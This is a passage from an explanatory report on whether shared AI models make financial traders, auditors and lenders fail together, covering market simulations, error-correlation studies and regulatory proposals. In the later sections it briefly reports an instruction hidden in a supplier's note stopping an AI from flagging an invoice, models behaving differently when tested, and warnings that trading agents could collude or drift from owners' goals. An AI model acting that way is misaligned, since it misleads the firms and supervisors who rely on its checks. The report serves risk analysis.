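Wang and Saxena also tested whether a mixture of the three models would be safer. The mixture helped only when the models reacted differently. All three tended to sell after the fake headline, and a mixed group of 200 traders crashed the market in 92 percent of runs, the same as DeepSeek alone. The mixture did reduce the fall after a large outside sale, because Luna didn't sell in response to prices. The sale lowered the price by 9.2 percent on its own, and the total fall was 17.3 percent with 400 DeepSeek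 traders and 12.8 percent with the mixture.

Changing the instructions could also create variety. When Wang and Saxena told the traders to act as five different kinds of investor, such as a cautious retiree or a day trader, 200 DeepSeek traders crashed the market in only 4 percent of headline runs. With 400 traders, drawing each trader's decision interval at random from one to ten minutes reduced crashes from all runs to 13 percent. But the market still crashed in every run with 400 traders of different investor types, and in 97 percent of runs with 600 traders using different intervals.

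A stop-loss rule did more damage than the models' own decisions. When Wang and Saxena added a rule that sold a trader's shares after a 3 percent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each sale pushed other traders past their limits, much as the insurers' formulas could in 1987. A limit that stopped traders from trading but did not sell their shares avoided this.

The exact number of traders needed for a crash has little meaning outside the simulation, because Wang and Saxena chose the size of the market to resemble a thinly traded stock. A crash took about ten times as many traders in a market ten times as deep. Selling on news of an accounting investigation isn't obviously foolish, and people have reacted to false news just as quickly. In 2000, a fake press release cost Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes.

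The models also didn't fall for all the same hoaxes. Wang and Saxena took a false report that hackers had posted on the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013, changed "Barack Obama" to "the President", and showed it to the models. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, but Luna nearly always held, usually replying that the report needed confirmation. With the original name, Gemini sold in 28 percent of cases instead of 96, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. It had probably learned about the hack in training. Tests based on famous frauds or crashes could therefore make a model look more careful than it would be with a new fraud or crash.

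### How far the results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the information the models received. The models acted most alike when they all received the same news and it made one trade obvious, as with the fake headline. Their trades differed more when they received different hints, or when the best choice depended on predicting other traders' actions. A fund manager could see both patterns from the same model on different days.

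Ross and colleagues found no clear effect of models coming from the same company, while Begin and colleagues found that errors were much less correlated between different models than between copies of one. These findings can both be right, because two different models from the same company are not copies. Consulting the same model twice adds very little, and consulting a different model adds more, but neither study shows that the second model needs to come from a different company.

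There is less evidence that AI would make investors more alike than they already are. Showing this requires a comparison with people, and in the herding experiment, which has the most direct one, the models herded less than people did. Saxena and colleagues also used results from people, and found that some models behaved like them and others were more stable. The other experiments show that models can act alike, but not that people in the same position would have acted less alike.

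The experiments also leave out the leverage that made the losses of August 2007 dangerous. The simulated traders mostly chose to sell, and no lender forced them to. If real funds used similar models with borrowed money, margin calls could force more sales after the first round, and the price might not recover as quickly as it did in the simulation.

None of the studies tested the strongest models available in autumn 2026. Begin and colleagues relied mainly on a small model from 2024, and Hansen and Lee on models from 2024 and early 2025. Anand and colleagues used a version of R1 from May 2025. The most capable model that Ross and colleagues tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the most capable that Saxena and colleagues tested included OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 3 Flash. Wang and Saxena used three more recent models, but at least two came from their makers' faster and cheaper lines.

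Stronger models might check a suspicious headline before selling, as Luna sometimes did. They might also be less likely to ignore earlier trades, the mistake that kept several of Hansen and Lee's models from herding. They could then make better individual decisions but herd more often.

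## Whether AI models miss the same errors when they check firms

Models that place similar trades may still differ when they read a company's accounts, because finding a fault is a different task from deciding whether to sell. The argument that they would fail together here too runs as follows:

1. A safeguard that protects one party can fail when others depend on it too. Portfolio insurers in 1987 needed other investors to buy while they sold, and the quantitative funds of 2007 needed funds with the same positions to keep them.
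2. Market discipline also needs the parties to differ. An auditor can overlook a fault without much harm if a lender or a large customer notices it, so they must not all make their mistakes on the same companies.
3. When all of them rely on a shared model, their mistakes tend to fall on the same companies.
4. A fault that one of them misses is therefore likely to escape the others.

The 1987 and 2007 episodes support only step 1, but the conclusion, step 4, follows from steps 2 and 3 alone. Step 3 is the most uncertain. Models may make the same mistakes, but the argument holds only if they do so more than the people they replace.

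### What a second check is worth

Score a checker 1 for missing a fault and 0 for catching it. If two checkers each miss a fraction $p$ of faults, each score has a variance of $p(1-p)$. The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both miss, minus $p^2$. It also equals the correlation $\rho$ times the variance, so

$$\Pr[\text{both miss}] = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two checkers each miss 10 percent of faults and their errors are independent, 1 percent of faults get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4 percent. The second checker then catches only 36 percent of the faults the first one missed, compared with 90 percent when their errors are independent.

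The formula covers only two checkers, and how much a third would help depends on why their misses coincide. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a model from reliability engineering in which every checker misses the faults in a shared blind spot and misses other faults independently. With the figures above, the blind spot contains 6.25 percent of all faults. A third checker of the same kind would lower the undetected share from 6.4 to about 6.3 percent, and adding more could never lower it below 6.25 percent.

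That is the worst case, as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, because the correlation between pairs of checkers doesn't determine how many faults all the checkers would miss. If faults range gradually from easy to hard, a third checker could reduce the undetected share to around 5 percent, even with the same correlation.

People also share blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Later theorists explained this by supposing that some inputs are hard for everyone. Correlated errors among AI models are therefore weak evidence for step 3 unless someone also tests people on the same cases.

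Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how well an internal audit team would do if it used the same family of model as the system it audits. Of the faults that system had missed, the team would find and report 5.9 percent in the two classes where it could detect anything, and none in the other two. The 5.9 percent figure assumes that 90 percent of the auditing model's misses have a common cause and that the team reports 60 percent of what it finds. Ghanem and Al-Bander did not measure either percentage, so their result shows how poorly the team could do if both assumptions hold.

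### How often models err together

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, uses existing test results. In one set, 71 models had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

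Two models from the same company agreed on 2 to 7 percentage points more of their wrong answers than two models from different companies. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. An auditor and a lender could therefore buy models from different companies and get nearly the same mistakes.

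However, these percentages cannot be used in the joint-miss formula. They measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while the formula requires how often they are wrong on the same cases. A checker that only decides whether to raise an alarm can miss a fault in only one way, so two checkers that both miss it always agree.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation the formula needs. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority view as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer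 than one such pair. A majority vote of the models was right 72.0 percent of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8 percent. With independent judges who had the same error rates, a majority vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

To test whether hard questions could explain the correlation, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. The correlation dropped to 0.06. This rules out difficulty that divides people as the explanation, but some questions may be easy for people and hard for models.

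Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the models. Step 3 needs this comparison, but the method favours the people because their majority vote set the right answers. If most of them misread a sentence in the same way, the misreading counted as correct, and any models that read it correctly were all marked wrong. On another test, where the right answers did not come from this vote, the models' errors had a correlation of 0.44, so the ambiguous sentences were not the only cause of the models' shared errors. Kohli gives no human figure for that test.

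A second study found similar values in a commercial task. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 AI judges to check labels for e-commerce products. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. If each checker missed 10 percent of faults, the correlations measured so far would have these effects:

| Pair of checkers | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
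| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Different families, *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Average pair, Kohli | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Same family, *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kohli | 0.60 | 6.4% |

Choosing a model from another family removes less than half of the shared errors beyond those expected from independent checkers. The most similar pair of models in Kohli's panel came from two competing companies. But nobody has measured these correlations on audits. Models that are wrong on a third of ambiguous sentences might err together more or less often on clear-cut frauds.

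Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared only models from different developers, and adjusted for accurate models agreeing more often by chance. Similarity rose from the weakest group to the strongest, and harder questions made only a slight difference. Better models still make fewer mistakes in total, so the share of faults that both checkers miss can fall even as the correlation rises. For example, if $p$ falls from 10 to 5 percent while the correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.6, that share falls from 4.6 to 3.1 percent.

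Different kinds of AI models can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when their instructions targeted one of that model's known weaknesses. Shared training could explain this, but so could disagreement among the people whose ratings served as the right answers, and the study could not separate the two explanations.

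### When a model checks another model's work

A shared model can cause problems even when only one outsider checks a company, because the company may have used a similar model to prepare its report. The checker's model may then miss the report's mistakes because it would have made the same ones.

In a related test by Goel and colleagues, nine models judged 39 other models' written answers to difficult questions, using their own knowledge to decide whether each answer was correct. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This was partly because some of the similar models were more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and score remained after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model correct on 71 percent of questions and a larger Llama model correct on 67 percent. On the multiple-choice version, which has known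 answers, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the same pattern. A model acting as judge overestimated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers it shared with them, and underestimated stronger ones. This is worrying for checks on firms' accounts, because a model would tend to miss the errors it would make itself.

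The effect of family alone looks smaller. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families choose between pairs of answers. To avoid mistaking better answers for favouritism, they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Judges chose their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more often than other judges did. The models also reversed their choice in 55 percent of pairs when the two answers swapped places, so an auditor using one of them would have had more reason to worry about the order of the documents than about who wrote them.

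### Tests on company accounts

Tests on real misstatements are rare. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 294 misleading passages from the filings of companies in SEC accounting and auditing enforcement cases. Asked whether each passage was misleading, the models flagged only 4 to 25 percent of them. GPT-5.5 and a much smaller Qwen model each flagged 12 passages, so even if they flagged none in common, they both missed at least 270 of the same passages.

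An overlap this large does not require the models' errors to be correlated. Two checkers that each miss 96 percent of faults will both miss about 92 percent of them even if their errors are independent. Liu and colleagues did not report how far the models' misses overlapped beyond this level. Their results suggest that firms relying on such models would miss many of the same faults even if they chose different models.

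The test was also very hard. The models saw only a passage from the filing, whereas an auditor can ask for the invoices, and many of the passages misled readers by leaving something out. In a separate task with 34 cases, the same models saw management's explanation of a change in profit together with figures, including corrected ones where available. All eight models called at least 33 of the 34 explanations misleading. A model that always gave this answer would have scored 100 percent, so the high scores do not show skill. They suggest that the models' suspicion depended heavily on what they were shown or asked. An auditor has to become suspicious before corrected figures exist.

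Liu and colleagues tested no human auditors, so their results don't show whether replacing people with these models would let more frauds through. The results are still a good reason not to clear a firm just because a model flagged no problems.

### When every firm chooses the best model

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that everyone can end up worse off when each company picks the most accurate model available, regardless of whether others use the same one. The proof covers a setting where two firms each hire one person.

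For example, suppose two firms, choosing in random order, each hire one of three candidates, two good and one bad. A shared algorithm ranks the bad candidate first 10 percent of the time, second 40 percent and last 50 percent. Each firm's own recruiters are less accurate and rank that candidate first 20 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 50 percent. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the bad candidate 50 percent of the time. If both use their recruiters, this happens 48 percent of the time, because the firm that chooses second uses a new ranking instead of taking the next name on the same list.

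Neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiters. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm's chance of a bad hire is 25 percent with the algorithm and about 26 percent with recruiters. If the rival uses recruiters, the chance is 17 percent with the algorithm and 24 percent with recruiters. Each firm therefore adopts the algorithm, and both end up slightly worse off than before it existed, with a 25 percent chance of a bad hire instead of 24. This can happen without any unusual event or hidden flaw in the algorithm.

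The loss in the example is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how large such a loss can get in its own model of a hiring market. The paper concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. Hiring differs from checking, because two firms cannot hire the same person but two lenders can both refuse the same company. The incentive still applies to checking, since an auditor who switches to the most accurate model gets the benefit, while investors and customers bear part of the loss of an independent opinion.

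Variety also has a drawback if it means using worse models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated a job market in which models ranked real CVs. Employers hired the best candidates when each used the latest model from a different company, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random. Among the arrangements that used models, hiring was worst when every employer used the same one. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, similarly conclude that several algorithms provide better information than a single algorithm that is only about as good as each of them. They also warn against condemning monoculture by a quick analogy with farming, and the same caution applies to analogies with stock market crashes.

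The joint-miss formula shows how accurate a shared model would have to be to do less harm than an auditor and a lender working separately. Suppose each misses 20 percent of faults, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4 because they read the same accounts. Together they fail to catch 10.4 percent of faults. A model that both rely on completely would do less harm if it missed fewer than 10.4 percent, about half as many as either misses alone. If their errors were independent, only 4 percent of faults would get past both, and the model would have to miss less than a fifth as many as either does alone. The case against a shared model therefore depends on how independent auditors' and lenders' errors are now, which none of these studies measured.

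### Silence instead of a crash

The comparison with 1987 and 2007 is weakest on how mistakes grow. An auditor who misses a fraud doesn't make the lender's model worse or force the lender to sell assets, so a small shared error has no obvious way to grow into a large one within days.

An auditor's mistake can gradually spread through trust, because a lender who knows that the auditor found nothing may look less carefully. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) provides evidence of a similar effect among models. It planted defects for AI auditors to find and sometimes showed them a wrong suggestion from an earlier step in the process. In one set-up, the auditors caught 45.2 percent of the defects without the suggestion and 4.1 percent with it. In a second, they caught 35.4 percent without it and 8.7 percent with it. An auditing model from another company was misled to a similar extent. Shared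 information can thus make checkers miss the same errors even if they use different models.

A company can keep borrowing while a fault goes unnoticed, so the eventual loss may be larger. Missed faults are also hard to study. Liu and colleagues could collect only misstatements that the SEC had found, and tests built on known cases like these leave out any fraud that every investor, auditor and regulator missed, which is the kind that matters most to the argument.

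Outsiders who find such a fault can profit from it, an opportunity with no close parallel among the 2007 funds that had to sell. If everyone else trusts the shared model, an investor who checks the company another way can sell its shares short before the fault becomes public. The profit grows as more people depend on the model, because the share price will be further from what the company is worth. Kleinberg and Raghavan similarly show that, under certain conditions, the firm that chooses second prefers an independent ranking to an equally accurate copy of the first firm's ranking.

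This is a serious objection to the idea that a shared blind spot could last indefinitely. But a short seller who is right early can lose money, because they pay to hold the position and the price may keep rising while everyone else's models rate the company well. Other checkers have a weaker incentive to expose errors. An auditor gets no share of the profit from exposing a client, and a customer who has doubts may go elsewhere without telling anyone.

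Dishonest managers can profit from a shared model too. If they know which model investors and auditors use, they can run a draft report through it and change the wording until the model flags nothing. If the checkers used several models that the managers couldn't identify, the managers would have to guess which wording would pass. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a related danger: an instruction hidden in a supplier's note can stop an AI system from reporting a suspicious invoice. A second system from the same model family would tend to follow the same instruction.

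### Whether checkers can be made to differ

Buying a model from another company is the simplest remedy, but its results are mixed. In *SynthAVE* the correlation was clearly lower between models from different families than between models from the same family. In Kohli's panel the difference was only about 0.05, and keeping just the best model from each company reduced the panel's worth from 2.2 votes to 1.9. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced an auditing model with one from a different family and found no gain in independence. The study's two larger judging models, which came from different families, gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong.

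Using several models worked best in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), in which five models looked for faults in a test used to evaluate AI systems. Together they found 20 of 24 known faults, while the best single model found 13. But three or more models agreed on only 11 faults, so a majority vote would have found fewer than the best model alone. This helps explain why Kohli's panel gained so little from voting. A second model is more useful when any checker can raise an alarm, although someone then has to deal with more false alarms. Market discipline can work like this if the one party that notices a problem can act on it or convince the others.

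Varying the instructions has been less effective at reducing shared errors. In Kohli's test, rewording the question left the correlation between errors almost unchanged. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46 and made the panel slightly less accurate.

Controlling what each checker sees looks more promising. The auditors in *Audit Without Verification* caught far more defects when they did not see the wrong suggestion. But the main auditing model's detection rate fell by 7 to 15 percentage points when a correct suggestion was hidden. An auditor can avoid most of this trade-off by recording a first verdict before looking at others' conclusions. Giving checkers different evidence may help further. A customer who counts deliveries or a lender who sees bank statements could catch a false sale that a model reading only the annual report would miss.

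Some checks don't need a language model. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of matching each invoice with a purchase order and a delivery record. A fixed rule can do this, and it shares no training data or writing style with the system it checks. It will catch every duplicate invoice if the records are complete. But it can't catch a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, and if it gets its records through the same faulty connection as the AI system, it will have the same gaps.

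Human review is an alternative, but *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses medicine to explain why its value is hard to establish. Two models can both be 90 percent accurate while one fails on the cases that doctors also get wrong and the other catches the doctors' mistakes. To tell them apart, a hospital would have doctors record a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer, then compare the errors case by case. This takes a very large sample because shared errors are rare. In the paper's example, a doctor and a model with independent errors would pass the test in only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60 percent of audits with 20,000.

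Accounting has far fewer known frauds to test on. Liu and colleagues' collection covers 84 companies. An audit firm could separate its staff from its models and have good reasons to expect independent errors, but with so few cases it would have trouble proving to investors that the errors are independent.

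## What supervisors know about shared models, and what they propose

An audit firm knows which AI models its own staff use, but not which ones its clients' lenders and customers use. Supervisors could ask all the firms they oversee which models they use. So far they have mainly asked how many firms use AI, how much it is allowed to do without human involvement, and who supplies it. They know much less about whether several firms rely on the same model for the same judgement.

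### Research assistants and systems that trade

The most detailed official figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86 percent used AI, up from 75 percent in 2024, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Part of the rise may be due to changes in the mix of firms and the scope of the questions, which Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. It also notes that most of the detailed results come from only 105 firms.

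Of those 105 firms, 80 percent had deployed AI agents, which can carry out multiple steps without a person directing each one. Most of these agents recommended actions, and people decided whether to take them and carried them out. Only 2 percent of the firms had agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10 percent expected agents to do things like execute trades, even counting planned deployments. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relays a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own. This presumably refers to newer AI systems, since big trading firms have used other automated programs to place orders for decades.

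Other surveys give very different numbers. *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, a UK government document, cites a survey from early 2025 in which only 21 percent of finance and property firms used AI. Larger firms adopt AI sooner, and the Bank and the FCA probably heard from more of them. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62 percent of financial firms had agents, and that 93 percent of those firms gave the agents autonomy. That is 58 percent of all the firms, compared with 2 percent in the Bank and FCA survey. The surveys probably define autonomy differently. An agent that files a document without asking has some autonomy, but far less than one that manages a portfolio.

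Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large institutions in July and August 2026. Six were using AI agents and five more were testing them, HK01 reports in *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. The uses included trading-related work, which could mean anything from checking a completed trade to placing an order.

These figures don't show how many investment funds let a language model place orders, but the number is probably small. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (*Agents of change*, 2026). A small number would not be very reassuring, because portfolio insurance covered only a small part of the US market in October 1987. A count of firms also leaves out their size, and the ten largest users in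 the UK survey ran 62 percent of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important.

Using AI models for research is low-risk if the worry is that machines will trade too fast. A person who has to approve each order slows the selling, and in Wang and Saxena's simulation the speed of the selling mattered as much as the amount. But if the worry is that investors will overlook the same fault in a company, research is where that would happen. A fund manager who reads a model's summary of the accounts instead of the accounts themselves still makes the decision, but gives up much of the independent check. In the surveys, this would count as decision support with a human in charge.

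### How many firms share a supplier

Outside suppliers provided 39 percent of the AI systems in the 2026 survey, and 53 percent of the highly important ones. In 2022 they provided 17 percent of AI uses, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 percent of the relationships firms reported, and the three largest model providers for 54 percent. The closest figures from 2024 are 73 and 44 percent, though the categories may not match exactly.

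The 79 percent figure is mainly evidence about outages. Two banks can rent computers from the same company and run different models on them. If that company has an outage, both banks have a problem, but they find out at once. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft and Google in November 2026 when it warned firms not to rely on a single provider of critical software. A faulty update is harder to notice. 凤凰网 points out that it could make several firms miscalculate their risks on the same day, even if none of them had made a bad judgement.

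The 54 percent figure is more relevant to the question of shared models, but it doesn't show how often firms use the same one. If the three largest providers have 18 percent each and the rest of the market is made up of tiny ones, two reported relationships with model providers, picked at random, have about a 10 percent chance of involving the same provider. If one provider has nearly all of the 54 percent, the chance is about 29 percent. Two firms with the same provider may also use its model for different tasks. Even a complete list of suppliers would understate the overlap, since models from competing companies make many of the same mistakes.

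The firms themselves often can't fill this gap. Only 24 percent said they thoroughly understood their suppliers' systems, according to 凤凰网, and 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for their most important bought-in systems. A supplier can truthfully assure a hundred clients that its model is accurate in 95 percent of cases without any of them learning which cases it gets wrong, or that the other 99 are relying on the same assurance.

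The surveys also cover only financial firms. A regulator could learn from them that two lenders use the same model, but not that a borrower's auditor and largest customer use it too.

The same problem exists internationally. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities, and its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) lists indicators they could track. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the FSB said this monitoring was at an "early stage" and that dependence on suppliers and correlations between markets were among the hardest risks to observe.

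### What officials have warned about

The Bank of England's 2025 report on AI in the financial system, *Financial Stability in Focus*, describes two dangers of shared models. Firms with similar models might take similar positions and sell together under stress, and a weakness in a widely used model might lead many lenders to misjudge the same risks.

Much of the recent discussion has been about trading. Breeden said at Sintra that agents could make markets more volatile if they responded the same way to the same triggers, especially if their goals drifted from those their owners had set. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for financial stability, gave a similar warning in November. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan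 Hall, a member of the committee, warned that trading agents might collude and threaten the supply of liquidity.

These warnings are about what could happen. A year earlier, Hall had told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

### Circuit breakers

After the 1987 crash, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms recommended circuit breakers, the oldest of the safeguards under discussion. These are price limits and trading halts coordinated across the markets for shares, futures and options. A pause would give brokers time to collect margin and give buyers time to find out how much was for sale.

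US exchanges introduced the first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988 and have changed the thresholds several times. Today a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops share trading for 15 minutes, a 13 percent fall stops it again, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. On 19 October 1987 the Dow was down about 13 percent at 2:00 p.m. and passed 20 percent in the last hour or so, so these rules would have interrupted the crash and then cut it short. They would not have removed the orders behind it, because the portfolio insurers' formulas would have required the same sales at the same prices the next morning.

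The evidence on whether trading halts calm a market is mixed. In October 1997, a 350-point fall in the Dow triggered a half-hour halt. The Dow lost another 200 points within about 25 minutes of reopening, and trading ended early. Investors may have hurried to sell before a second halt stopped them from trading. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker, which ended trading early on two of its first four days. China then dropped it. Its thresholds of 5 and 7 percent were so close together that the first halt served as a warning of the second. In March 2020, the US circuit breaker halted trading on four days, and the S&P 500 never fell the 13 percent needed to trigger a second halt. That is a better record, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

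August 2007 shows a bigger gap in circuit breakers. The S&P 500 never fell 3 percent in a day that week, so no breaker tied to the index would have stopped trading while market-neutral funds were losing heavily. US exchanges now also pause trading in individual shares that move too far within minutes. Radian's brief plunge on 6 August might have triggered such a pause, but most of the funds' losses came from much smaller moves in many shares.

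If many models sell on a fake headline, a 15-minute trading halt may give someone enough time to phone the company and check the story. A halt won't help with a fraud that every model has overlooked, because the price won't have moved to trigger one.

### Testing many firms' models together

When a fund tests its own model, it learns what it would sell after a fall in prices, but not what everyone else would sell. A supervisor can estimate the combined effect by giving many firms the same scenario, asking what each would do, working out how their trades together would move prices, and then asking again at the new prices. Breeden said that the Bank already had experience with such multi-round exercises, and that AI made them more important. They directly address the problem in Stein's theory, because each firm responds to prices that include the effect of traders it cannot see.

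With AI agents, supervisors could run some of these tests without asking the firms. The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched such a simulation in June 2026. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) has language models manage portfolios in an artificial market. BIS says the project will compare them with simple rule-based programs, find out what makes their behaviour correlated, see whether stress amplifies the correlation, and test ways to change it. The comparison is a good idea because several of the academic experiments could not separate effects specific to language models from what any similar traders would have done. BIS lists the project as ongoing and has not yet published its findings.

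The Bank has cited this kind of work to defend itself against the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank denied the accusation.

Even a good simulation may not predict how funds will trade, because a supplier can update its model the week after the test, and a fund's private instructions may matter more than the model. Breeden noted evidence that some models behave differently when tested. A supervisor would also have to simulate borrowing accurately, because borrowing turned a modest loss into a rout in 2007.

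To test for shared misjudgement, a supervisor could plant faults in realistic company accounts, have auditors and lenders run them through their usual process, and count the faults that everyone missed. Comparing that number with each firm's separate miss rate would show how independent the checks were. Project Logos will not provide this because it studies portfolio managers. The planted cases would be expensive to write, and they would be useless once they leaked, because suppliers could train their models on them.

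### Disclosing which models firms use

Most of the supplier data comes from surveys, so requiring firms to report which model they use for which decision would be a clear improvement. Of these safeguards, only this one would help equally with simultaneous selling and shared misjudgement, though it would only show where firms use the same models, not reduce the overlap. Reporting should cost firms little, at least for models they buy directly. A model built into another supplier's product would be harder to trace.

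Grossman's theory supports making the reports public, so that other investors can keep money ready to buy. But some might sell first, as traders apparently did in October 1987. Publishing the names of the models that auditors use would also help dishonest managers tailor their own reports to those models. Reporting only to the supervisor avoids both problems but leaves other investors uninformed. A supervisor could compromise by publishing only totals.

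The Treasury Committee wanted to go further and bring large AI and cloud companies under the UK's rules for critical third parties, which let regulators set standards for suppliers that many financial firms depend on. This would mostly guard against outages, but a supplier can meet every reliability standard and still give thousands of users the same wrong answer.

### A switch to halt AI trading

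Breeden also raised the idea of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She offered this as a question for simulations to explore, not as a plan. UK and EU rules already require algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel all their own orders at once, so the new part would be a switch that covers every firm.

The best evidence for it comes from Wang and Saxena's simulation, in which a limit on trading prevented a cascade of sales. But a switch that stops only AI traders helps only if they are trying to sell more than they are trying to buy. Suppose AI systems want to sell $6 billion of shares and buy $4 billion, while everyone else wants to sell $3 billion and buy $2 billion. Stopping the AI systems cuts the excess of sell orders over buy orders from $3 billion to $1 billion. If the AI systems instead want to sell $4 billion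 and buy $6 billion, while everyone else wants to sell $5 billion and buy nothing, stopping the AI systems raises the excess from $3 billion to $5 billion.

Nobody could know which case they were in without data on who was trading, and the Task Force took about two months to assemble that data for 1987. A halt can easily remove buyers, as New York's restriction on index arbitrage did in that crash. The authorities would also have to decide whether a trade counts as an AI trade when a person has approved a model's recommendation. If the switch covered only fully autonomous agents, it would currently apply to very few firms.

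For auditors and lenders, the equivalent would be an order to stop using a model with a known defect. Such an order could prevent further errors, but someone would first have to find the defect by other means, and firms that had cut their staff might be unable to continue the work.

### The case for existing rules

The FCA published examples of good practice in October 2026 but proposed no new rules, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee that month that the priority was to make full use of the regulator's existing powers. Legal 500 reports that Hall did not call for new regulations either. He argued that delegating decisions to an agent with its own aims is an old problem, and that firms should make their AI agents comply with existing rules. Oezcan (2025), presenting the FSB's work, similarly said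 that existing frameworks address many of the vulnerabilities, though data gaps remain.

This argument is strong for simultaneous selling. Limits on leverage, margin requirements and circuit breakers work the same way whether a formula, a person or a language model chose the trades. The funds of August 2007 would have been much safer with leverage of 2 than of 8, and supervisors could have enforced a lower limit without inspecting the funds' models. Rules written for the AI of 2026 might also be out of date by the time they took effect.

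Breeden was less confident. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said, and she thought it unrealistic to expect a person to oversee everything an agent does. Agents could complete several rounds of trading before anyone had read the first recommendation.

The case is weaker for shared misjudgement, because existing rules make each firm responsible for its own use of AI. A lender can test its model, document the results, keep a person in charge and meet every requirement without knowing that nine other parties have already checked the same company with the same model. No firm has a duty to know this, and most have no way of finding out. This gap has little to do with how autonomous the models are. The FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to serious AI failures and near misses, which should help with errors that someone notices. But if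 every lender's model had approved the same fraudulent accounts, no lender would have an incident to report until the company ran out of money.
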